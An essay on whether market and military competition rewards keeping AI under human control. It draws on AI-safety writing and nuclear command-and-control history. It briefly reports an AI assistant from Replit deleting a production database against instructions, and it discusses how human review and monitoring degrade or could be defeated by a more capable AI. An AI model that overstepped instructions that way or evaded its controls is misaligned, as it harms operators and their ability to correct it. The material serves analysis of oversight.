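# Does Competition Reward Controllable AI?

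## What controllable AI means, and the claim that competition rewards it

Any organisation that uses an AI system has to decide how much the system may do before a person steps in. A bank can let software approve loans outright or have a loan officer sign each one. An army can let a drone choose its target or make it wait for an order. Many writers on AI safety expect competition to push organisations towards less human control, because those that wait for human approval will lose to those that don't. Other writers expect roughly the opposite, because they think commanders, customers and regulators prefer systems they can predict, steer and stop, so competition can favour organisations that keep their AI under control.

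Some of that disagreement is about words. Controllability means the degree to which the people responsible for a system can predict it, direct it, correct it and stop it. The operator is the person or organisation that decides how to use an AI system and how closely to supervise it. This is usually the bank or the army, and only sometimes the company that trained the model. The International Organization for Standardization's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers more than stopping a system. It also covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control is handed over, and what resources the handover takes.

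### Four things "controllable" can mean

A system is predictable if its operator can tell in advance what it will do, and especially when it will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and defines ways to measure it for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. One measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate over several runs of a task. An agent that always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance of success on every task scores 0. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that reports average success, but an operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails and can't do this with the second. Rabanser and colleagues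 tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had improved considerably but reliability only slightly.

A steerable system follows the operator's instructions, stays within set limits, and changes course when corrected. Capable systems can be bad at this. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live one a business runs on) despite instructions forbidding it.

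Stopping a system is a separate matter. Somebody with the power to stop it has to notice the problem and act before the damage happens. Stopping the Replit assistant after it had deleted the database would have achieved nothing, so a stop switch is most useful where people can also undo what the system did.

Human review means that a person checks an AI output or action before it takes effect and can change or reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this having the human in the loop. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the goals and looks at results in aggregate. Approval in the loop gives the most control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute this to "approval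 fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long use of automation also erodes the skills a reviewer needs. For these reasons, the presence of a reviewer is weak evidence that anyone is in control.

These four don't always occur together in practice, and much of the argument about competition goes wrong by treating them as one. A company that stops checking every action may still have control of its system if it can predict what the system will do and shut it down. A customer who pays extra for a chatbot that invents fewer facts is buying predictability, which isn't evidence that the customer would also pay somebody to read every answer.

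It also matters who holds the control. When a hospital uses a model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), the developer can retrain the model or cut off access. The hospital decides which tasks the model gets and who reviews them, and the doctor at the screen decides whether to read the output. A regulator may be able to halt the arrangement. The developer may also impose a usage restriction, a limit set by an AI vendor on what its customers may do with the model. This gives the developer a form of control, but it means the model may refuse the hospital's instructions. So "buyers prefer controllable AI" can easily mean that buyers prefer AI that only they control.

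### The argument from speed

The argument that competition forces humans out rests on the fact that a process can only run as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose a job takes ten hours of machine work and one hour of human approval. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes one hour of each, so approval takes up half the time and dropping it would double the output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to companies that use AI agents for their own AI research. It cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, such a session would finish in a fifth of the time. As a company automates more stages, the remaining human stages take up a larger share of the total time, and a rival that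 drops them pulls ahead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern had earlier argued more generally that AIs that act are more competitive than AIs that only advise, and also become more intelligent, so a world that restricts itself to advisers is in an unstable equilibrium.

### The case that competition favours control

A defender of the counterclaim can accept all of that arithmetic. Operators want speed, among other things, but errors also have consequences, which might affect the people who choose between speed and care in three ways. Buyers may prefer a reliable system or pay more for it. Liability law may make a company pay for the harm its system does. Regulators may refuse permission to operate, or withdraw it after an accident.

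Of the ways competition might reward controllable AI, demand from buyers has the most enthusiastic advocates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that his company had designed Claude for "safety and controllability" from the beginning, and that many early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable. Three years later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling AI safety the "highest-level focus" and wrote that this positioning had reassured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors'. Fortune's feature *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited that focus with helping the company, then valued at $183 billion, win over big business. Amodei, however, is selling the product. He described these customers as wanting a model that behaves predictably and does not make things up, which is not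 evidence for or against demand for keeping a person in the loop.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the counterclaim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work, driven mainly by market forces, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They think regulation can and should add to the pressure.

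Narayanan and Kapoor write that human approval of every AI decision is an extreme form of oversight, which in most settings greatly reduces the benefit of automation. It then either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They therefore accept the speed argument in full for this kind of control, but they deny that the only alternative is to hand safety decisions over to the AI. Companies can audit a system before they deploy it and monitor it afterwards, calling in a person only when it departs from expected behaviour. They can limit its access to what the task needs, make its actions reversible, and build in circuit breakers that halt it automatically past a set threshold. Stock exchanges added circuit breakers of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Most of these measures take far less time than having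 a person approve every action.

Operators will always be tempted to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end, but the larger the task, the harder it is to see what the system is doing, and the resulting errors act as a natural check in the market by slowing adoption. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to be much use as a warning.

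Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis depends on companies bearing the consequences of poor safety. They accept that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and they name American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Those races happened because companies could leave the consequences to others, and they ended once regulation made the companies bear them. Their main example of a market that worked is self-driving cars, and their example of one that failed is social media. People can trace the harm from a vehicle crash to the product fairly easily, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to users, so social media companies faced few consequences.

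They also exclude military AI from the analysis, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics. This is a large exclusion because the speed argument is most intuitive in war. The claim that commanders prefer AI they can control therefore needs support from other sources.

### Replies to the counterclaim

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within about a decade, answered the essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its central objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to adopt a sepsis predictor, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. Another study found that use of AI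 among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which went on an hours-long tirade as "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for red flags is still making the decision, so the figure shows people bypassing institutional control more than giving up human review. People who use a chatbot inside a site they already visit are hardly comparing suppliers. The point about aggressive adopters still holds despite both objections. If one company in ten drops its safeguards and takes business from the other nine, the preferences of the cautious majority no longer matter much. The AI Futures Project adds that AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at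 using AI, so the usual limits on adoption are weakest there.

The group's other objection is about how long control can last. It agrees that auditing, monitoring and similar measures belong in any safety plan, but it thinks they suit the early period, while AI is close to human level and people can still contain it. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which has excellent computer security and still has to worry about whether its own staff work for the enemy. If an AI system becomes able to defeat its controls, buying more of them no longer reduces the error rate.

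A simpler reply, which needs no forecast, is that human approval always takes time. Better interfaces can shorten each review and better monitoring can reduce the number of reviews, but a person who really reads something before it takes effect adds a delay that a competitor without human review avoids. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about approval fatigue, operators may accept this delay and still catch few errors. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute the delay. Their case for controllability depends partly on giving up most human review, so citing them for the view that markets will keep people in the loop is a misreading.

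### Does alignment cost anything?

A parallel debate concerns the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time given up to make an AI system behave as intended. It bears on the counterclaim because developers need no particular incentive to adopt a control that requires no such sacrifice. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With "No Tax", an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys its performance.

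AE Studio, a company with an alignment research programme, argued in 2024 that the alignment tax can be negative. Its essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* asked whether alignment might improve the product. A follow-up about AI policy in Washington, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, made the argument in full. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic. Every major developer now uses it, whether or not they care about that goal, because customers want a model that does what they ask. A raw language model can produce a far wider range of text, but hardly anybody wants to buy one. Customers willingly give up that range for reliability, and on this view the constraint is a large part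 of what they pay for.

RLHF is a strong example. The ten research papers that AE Studio lists alongside it vary in strength. One trained models to criticise wrong answers instead of imitating right ones, and got better results in mathematics from about 50,000 examples. That is a good result, but it is not obvious why it counts as alignment rather than just a better way to teach mathematics. Another, by Lin and colleagues, found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gives the best balance between old abilities and new behaviour. That remedy is only needed if RLHF weakens the old abilities, which is an alignment tax.

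*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the same work by Lin and colleagues as evidence for the tax. In that work, RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, and a slight loss remained after the remedies. The survey also reports that Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) on two safety datasets and found that the safer the model became, the more its general ability dropped. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work on the reverse effect, in which training a model to reason severely hurt its safety.

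Newer papers are less pessimistic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from improved alignment, with what it calls a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low, in added complexity as well as lost performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that studies in this area measure quite different things and concludes that they do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss. That seems about right, because the tax depends on the technique and is sometimes small enough that a developer would accept it just to have a more usable product.

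The evidence for a negative alignment tax supports the view that competition favours steerable and predictable AI, but gives almost no support to the view that it favours human review. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates three kinds of tax: worse performance, the cost of development, and the time it takes to get an aligned model ready for deployment. He warns that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain significant taxes. Alignment training can make a model more capable, but a person who has to approve its actions will still take time over each one.

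### When control pays the operator

Most of the arguments so far concern the size of one term or another in the same calculation. Let p0 be the chance that an action goes wrong without control, and p1 the chance with it. H is the harm that one error does, c is the cost of the control per action, and d is the operator's loss from the delay. One more quantity, the borne share s, is the fraction of the harm from an error that falls on the operator who chose the level of control. Control lowers the operator's expected loss on each action by s × H × (p0 − p1), so it pays when

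s × H × (p0 − p1) > c + d

Suppose an error does $50,000 of harm, and control cuts the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Control then prevents $40 of harm per action on average (0.0008 × $50,000). It costs $18 per action, of which $8 is the control itself and $10 is the delay. An operator who bears all of the harm (s = 1) saves $40 by spending $18, and so keeps the control. An operator who bears a quarter of it (s = 0.25) saves only $10, and so drops the control. The break-even share is 0.45. By dropping control, the operator with s = 0.25 gains $8 per action, while everyone else loses $30. A competitor that keeps control out of conscience bears that $8 cost itself.

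Buyers, courts and regulators raise s, the share of the harm that the operator bears, when a customer leaves after a failure, a court awards damages or a regulator revokes a licence. The speed argument is about d, the cost of delay. When s = 1 in the example, control pays until the delay costs more than $32 per action, and d tends to grow as rivals speed up. A negative alignment tax would make c negative, and if that saving exceeded the cost of delay, control would pay even for an operator who bore none of the harm.

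More reliable AI systems weaken the business case for supervising them, unless the harm from the remaining errors grows in proportion. If a better model errs 1 time in 2,500 without control and 1 time in 5,000 with it, the saving from control falls to $10, and even the operator with s = 1 gives control up. A tired reviewer who catches one error in five, instead of the four an alert reviewer catches, has the same effect on the saving.

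*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, gives the best account of why s may be low for AI. It starts from a standard result in the economics of product safety: if markets work well and both companies and customers know how much harm to expect, companies invest the socially right amount in preventing it. AI departs from these conditions in several ways. The harm often falls on people who are not customers, as when a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the accused and not the court that bought it. Some harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, is too diffuse to attribute to any one company. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. A firm worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can bear at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest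 accidents.

Regulation could make up the difference, but Askell and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies can move to another country, and reactive rules come late for systems that act much faster than people. They also noted that there was little AI-specific regulation at the time. The European Union's AI Act now requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, although requiring oversight does not make the people doing it more alert.

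Competition can then weaken whatever incentive for safety is left. If being first is worth a lot, each company gains by moving a little money from safety to speed, and its rivals do the same. Askell and colleagues argue that this could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom in this way. The most plausible explanation Askell and colleagues give is that liability, regulation and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of a safety failure. They admit that first-mover advantages do not always exist and that late entrants often do better, and they describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

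The inequality assumes that the operator knows p0 and p1, but errors this rare are hard to measure. Over 1,000 actions, the operator in the example should expect one error without the control and 0.2 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The difference becomes visible only after about 10,000 actions, with about ten errors against two, and by then the model may have been replaced. Published tests help little because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, popular benchmarks measure capability, not reliability. Buyers are even less able to judge reliability. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers trying to evaluate aviation software, and add that developers may be overconfident about their own systems. An operator who underestimates p0 may drop a control that saves more than it costs.

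The operator also has to be the one who holds the control. When a doctor consults a chatbot through a private account, the doctor decides how much review its answers get, but the hospital may be held responsible for a mistake. A vendor decides how often its agent asks for permission, but loses very little if the agent deletes a customer's database. The customer might gladly spend $18 on a control that saves $40, but can't if the vendor never built it.

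## Nuclear weapons: how positive control was adopted

Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis leaves out military commanders, whose longest record of choosing between control and speed comes from nuclear weapons. Since 1945 governments have had to decide how many people, codes and messages should be required to use a weapon, while facing rivals who might destroy them if they were too slow. The American record is unusually open because historians have spent decades getting the papers declassified.

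American designers must make nuclear weapons that always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, which they call the always/never requirement. According to *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, which developed many of the safeguards, "never" covers accidents, equipment failures, human mistakes and malice.

The two halves conflict because anything that can block a wrongful use can also block a rightful one. Suppose an officer who can fire a weapon alone would fire without an order once in 1,000 chances and fail to act on a real order once in 100. Now suppose there are two such officers, who err independently. If both must agree, wrongful use falls to one in a million, but the weapon fails on about two real orders in 100. If either can fire alone, failures fall to one in 10,000, but wrongful uses double to about two in 1,000. Better officers or equipment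 can reduce both kinds of error, but changing how many of the same officers must agree reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

The first American safeguard was to keep the bombs in pieces. According to the historian Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, the military held the casings and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores. This prevented the military from firing a bomb without permission while its core was in a civilian vault, but it also delayed authorized use, because someone had to fetch the core first. By the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency in January 1961, the armed forces held 90% of the weapons, and newer designs had the core sealed inside. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, found that officials had defended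 civilian custody rigidly and then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew. This is what the speed argument predicts. Later controls delayed firing far less.

### Bombers that turn back

Positive control, in American nuclear practice, means that forces act only on a valid order from the proper authority. Some writers use the term only for one procedure, which Eisenhower approved in 1958 for the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the long-range nuclear force. SAC had proposed it, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Soviet missiles were about to cut the warning time before an attack from hours to minutes, and any bomber still on the runway would be lost.

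Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the sequence for the public. On a warning, SAC's commander or his deputy ordered the alert crews into the air. They flew towards their targets as far as a "Fail Safe" point, which varied with the mission, and had to turn round there unless they had received a coded order to proceed. According to an Air Force film of 1963–64, which Burr (2010) published with notes, a crew that received the order had to authenticate it and then act together to release the bombs.

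Under positive control, a bomber crew that receives no order to attack returns home. If crews instead attacked unless recalled, a broken radio could start a war. But positive control also lets an enemy stop the attack by destroying SAC's headquarters before it sends the order, so SAC kept a command post in the air at all times from February 1961.

The Air Force liked the procedure because it reduced the risk of launching bombers early. In a 1958 memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that the coming warning radars would be prone to false targets. He argued that nobody would want to launch missiles on such doubtful evidence, because they "could not be turned back", but that bombers could launch at once "without the slightest risk should the alert prove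 to be false".

That last claim was too strong. Loaded bombers in the air can crash, and SAC's related practice of keeping some B-52s airborne at all times ended after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive debris. Control also depended a good deal on obedience. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whose memoir Burr cites, wrote that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes a stricter control on at least some bombs. It records a February 1961 briefing in which a Pentagon official said that the "Go" signal carried an element (its name is censored) without which certain weapons, presumably newer ones, would not function.

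### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The second control began with a congressional tour of NATO bases in Europe in late 1960. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected the bases with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one airfield Agnew saw West German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. According to the retelling in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

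The law required American custody of these weapons. According to the February 1961 briefing, custody at one base meant an American officer sitting near a telephone in the pilots' ready room and one American serviceman standing inside the fence with two armed aircraft. Some other weapons needed two keys, one of them American, but a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, called the arrangement "just a token custody on our part". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country.

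Agnew's remedy became the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. The lock sits inside the weapon and interrupts the arming circuits. Two custodians opened an early version by connecting a decoder by cable and dialling in a four-digit code, of which each man knew only two digits. The lock then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open. With a PAL installed, an allied air force could keep an American bomb on its own aircraft but could not use it without the code.

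President John F. Kennedy halted deliveries of weapons to the European allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver them. This was the broadest of the five options his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him.

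In his covering memorandum in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Wiesner named four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and keeping a seized weapon from working. He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against the psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a captured weapon if the captors had time to work on it, because that would need a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tried to bypass the lock. Long-range missiles and most bombs would get the electromechanical lock. Some bombs would temporarily have a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and Wiesner had no solution for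 the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

Locking all the weapons would take until August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to do it. That sum is trivial compared with the damage one stolen bomb could do, so cost was never the obstacle. Commanders objected to the delay the locks would add and to the chance that the code would never arrive.

### What the Joint Chiefs objected to

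The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Holifield's committee that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device introduced too hastily.

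Wiesner had anticipated this. He wrote that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American custodian standing beside the weapon, so in an emergency a president could release the codes and return to the readiness of 1962. But the codes would have to be released before the telephone lines were cut, and the committee had found one NATO base that relied on commercial lines. Once the codes were out, the lock would no longer restrain troops in a crisis, which was one of Wiesner's reasons for wanting it. The Chiefs were right that a lock can't raise safety and readiness at the same time, but it let a president choose between them and change that choice by sending a message.

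The legislators and the generals partly agreed about locks. Both supported locking weapons that foreigners might reach, and both had doubts about locking weapons that only Americans held. Lemnitzer conceded that locks served a useful purpose in some places. The committee that had raised the alarm thought Kennedy had gone too far, because it saw no need to lock weapons on American ships and "completely in our own hands".

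The engineers first called the device a "prescribed" action link. The name changed to "permissive", which sounded less like a restriction, as a small concession to the military. The administration went ahead, and by March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). The arrangement was still in place in 2021, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimated that about 100 American nuclear weapons were stored in five NATO countries, with the codes kept in America.

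### The missile code of eight zeros

According to a well-known story, the code for launching America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000 for years. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later worked at Princeton. In a 2004 essay he alleged that the Air Force had chosen the zeros because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one, and that this violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military, in a reply to Congress, flatly denied ever using such a code to enable a Minuteman.

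Blair (2015) answered with documents. The Minuteman manual of June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and gives 00000000 as their normal setting. The launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. Blair, who had followed that checklist, recalled that it included checking that the wheels read zero. The best support is SAC's declassified history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and fit a new panel that would work only with an unlock code sent with the launch order.

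The story is substantially true, though it misleadingly suggests a careless password. The launch centre had a lock, and the crew had everything needed to open it. Until 1977 a Minuteman crew could launch without a code from outside, and the only safeguards were procedures such as the rule that two people must always be present. The link to Kennedy's order is weaker. That order, NSAM 160, covered weapons in NATO commands, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials postponed a decision on Minuteman until they had a feasibility report.

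According to Blair, the Air Force finally installed real codes to save money. SAC wanted to run the same missiles with fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That broke the two-person rule, and the external code made up for it. Safety alone had not been reason enough to install the codes for the previous 15 years. The Air Force is now proud of them. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, officers explain that crews need codes both to enable and to launch the current Minuteman III.

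### What control made possible

All three cases support the counterclaim, if "control" means the ability to recall, lock or unlock a weapon quickly. Recall let SAC launch bombers on a warning that might be false, which it would not do with missiles. Locks let Kennedy resume sending weapons to allies whose pilots he didn't trust with them. External codes let SAC cut its crews. Each control gave the people running the force an option they wanted that had been too dangerous without it.

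Not everyone involved wanted these controls, though. SAC proposed positive control for its bombers, but civilians imposed PALs on the services. One explanation is that a president bore a larger share of the consequences of misuse than a SAC commander did. The president answered to the country and its allies for an unauthorised explosion anywhere in the force, while a SAC commander answered above all for getting his bombers away in time. Wainstein and colleagues note the suggestion that in its first years SAC considered time as much its enemy as the Russians. Because SAC gave so much weight to delay and so little to misuse by its own crews, it could rationally resist locks such as PALs.

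No war tested these choices, so nobody knows whether a force with locks would have lost to one without them. The evidence concerns what governments chose under the threat of war, and they sometimes decided against such controls.

### Authority given in advance

Centralised control can fail if the centre is destroyed. Officials at the 1961 briefing heard that a few weapons on Washington, Omaha and Norfolk could theoretically prevent the order to attack from going out. They also heard that the military wasn't worried, because aircraft commanders were loyal Americans who would know what to do. Marvin Stern, the Pentagon official who gave the briefing, pointed out that a pilot at Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud from an accident at SAC's headquarters, 40 miles away, and conclude that the war had started.

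Eisenhower responded by authorising some nuclear use in advance. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the orders that followed from a presidential authorisation of May 1957. A few top commanders could use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or on major American forces abroad if there was no time or no way to reach the president. The attack on those forces did not have to be nuclear. Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself, and the authority lasted only until somebody could contact the president or his successor. Even with this advance authority, the planners relied on being able to recall bombers. The advance instructions to the Atlantic commander, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required him to alert his bombers that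 they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

Advance delegation is technically compatible with positive control, because the proper authority has given a valid order. Its flaw is that the authority gives the order years early, without knowing the facts. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept the arrangement. By 1968 the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, quotes Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, as saying of the plan he wanted replaced, "This was dangerous." Johnson narrowed the instructions that October, with the agreement of all the Joint Chiefs. For most of the 1960s, therefore,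 officials were fitting code locks to bombs in Europe while maintaining delegation so that the president's absence would not prevent a nuclear response.

### Launch on warning

Missiles brought back a problem that recall had solved for bombers. A land-based missile may be destroyed in its silo if its launch is delayed, but it can't be recalled once launched. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead lands.

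The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND put the time from a presidential decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude at about seven minutes, according to documents gathered by the National Security Archive (2019). With 15 minutes' warning, that leaves about eight minutes to check the alarm, find the president, advise him and get an answer. The president still makes the decision, so this counts as human review under the definition used here, but he could probably review very little in that time. The alarm could also be false, as in November 1979, when the North American air defence command received a mistaken warning of a Soviet attack.

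A witness later recalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that took a force of 10,000 Minuteman missiles. If a force is large enough, or well enough protected, to survive a first strike, its leaders can wait before deciding whether to launch. Delay is then less dangerous, so careful control is less of a military disadvantage, even with the same locks and codes.

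His successors took a different course. In the late 1970s the Carter administration added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan, arguing that it would strengthen deterrence. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, urged his superiors to cancel it because he thought the warning systems weren't good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors disregarded the advice. Ronald Reagan's directive said the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but it left the possibility open to keep Moscow uncertain. George W. Bush, as a candidate, criticised the high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. The option survived four decades of objections from people who had seen the plans because officials feared losing missiles in their silos.

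### The Soviet choice

Soviet leaders made nearly the opposite choice about delegation. According to Blair (2014), they refused to give generals launch authority in advance because doing so was anathema in a political culture of top-down control. They faced the same danger of losing their leadership in a first strike, so they dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand", an apparatus that automated retaliation. In some accounts, duty officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, so how automatic the system was remains in dispute.

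This suggests that a desire for control may not keep humans involved. The Americans trusted senior officers to act if the president was gone, while the Soviet leadership trusted its officers less and turned to machinery partly for that reason. A machine that does only what the leadership built it to do can look more controllable than a general who can make his own decisions, at least until the machine receives bad data. Moscow also moved towards launch on warning as its sensors improved, and the National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks of October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia still has this posture.

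### Commitments on AI and nuclear use

Public commitments on AI mainly concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement, a single sentence in the account of a summit, did not define human control, provide for verification or cover conventional autonomous weapons.

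A month later Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In 2026 that law is a firmer basis for American policy than the Lima statement, which does not bind Biden's successor. China's declared policy is still never to use nuclear weapons first, which ought to make it easier to wait before launching. But the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military describe work on an "early warning counterstrike", which means launch on warning.

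Neither government gives up much by keeping the final decision human, because no leader wants to give that decision away. The American review of 2022 went further by including the actions that inform the decision, such as detecting an attack and judging whether the alarm is real. The Lima sentence does not mention those steps, which take up most of the few minutes a president has to decide and are therefore where AI would save the most time.

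## Autonomous weapons: what officers trust and what jamming does to control

The Lima statement did not cover conventional weapons, where software already makes decisions that people used to make. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to fire, and the pilot of a small attack drone may lose contact with it just before it hits. If competition removes people from decisions anywhere, it is likely to do so here.

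A commander still has good reasons to refuse a weapon that is fast but unpredictable. It may kill his own troops or upset a plan. If it destroys a bridge that the infantry was about to cross, it does more harm than a slower weapon that arrives late. The commander also has to answer for what the weapon does, since software can't be held responsible.

Soldiers worry a good deal about friendly fire. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, on behalf of the Army's armaments development centre. In written answers, some wanted a lethal autonomous weapon to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and others wanted 100% and no chance of friendly fire. Soldiers also asked for emergency stops and expected to have to stay near the weapon and watch it closely, which would offset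 some of the labour it saves. Opinions ranged from never using such a weapon to letting it choose and attack targets alone. Some of the samples were tiny.

Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* argued in 2020 that operators who don't trust a system will hesitate to follow its recommendations, so the military may not get the speed it paid for. Yet only 11 of the 287 AI research components in that year's military science programmes mentioned trust.

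### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

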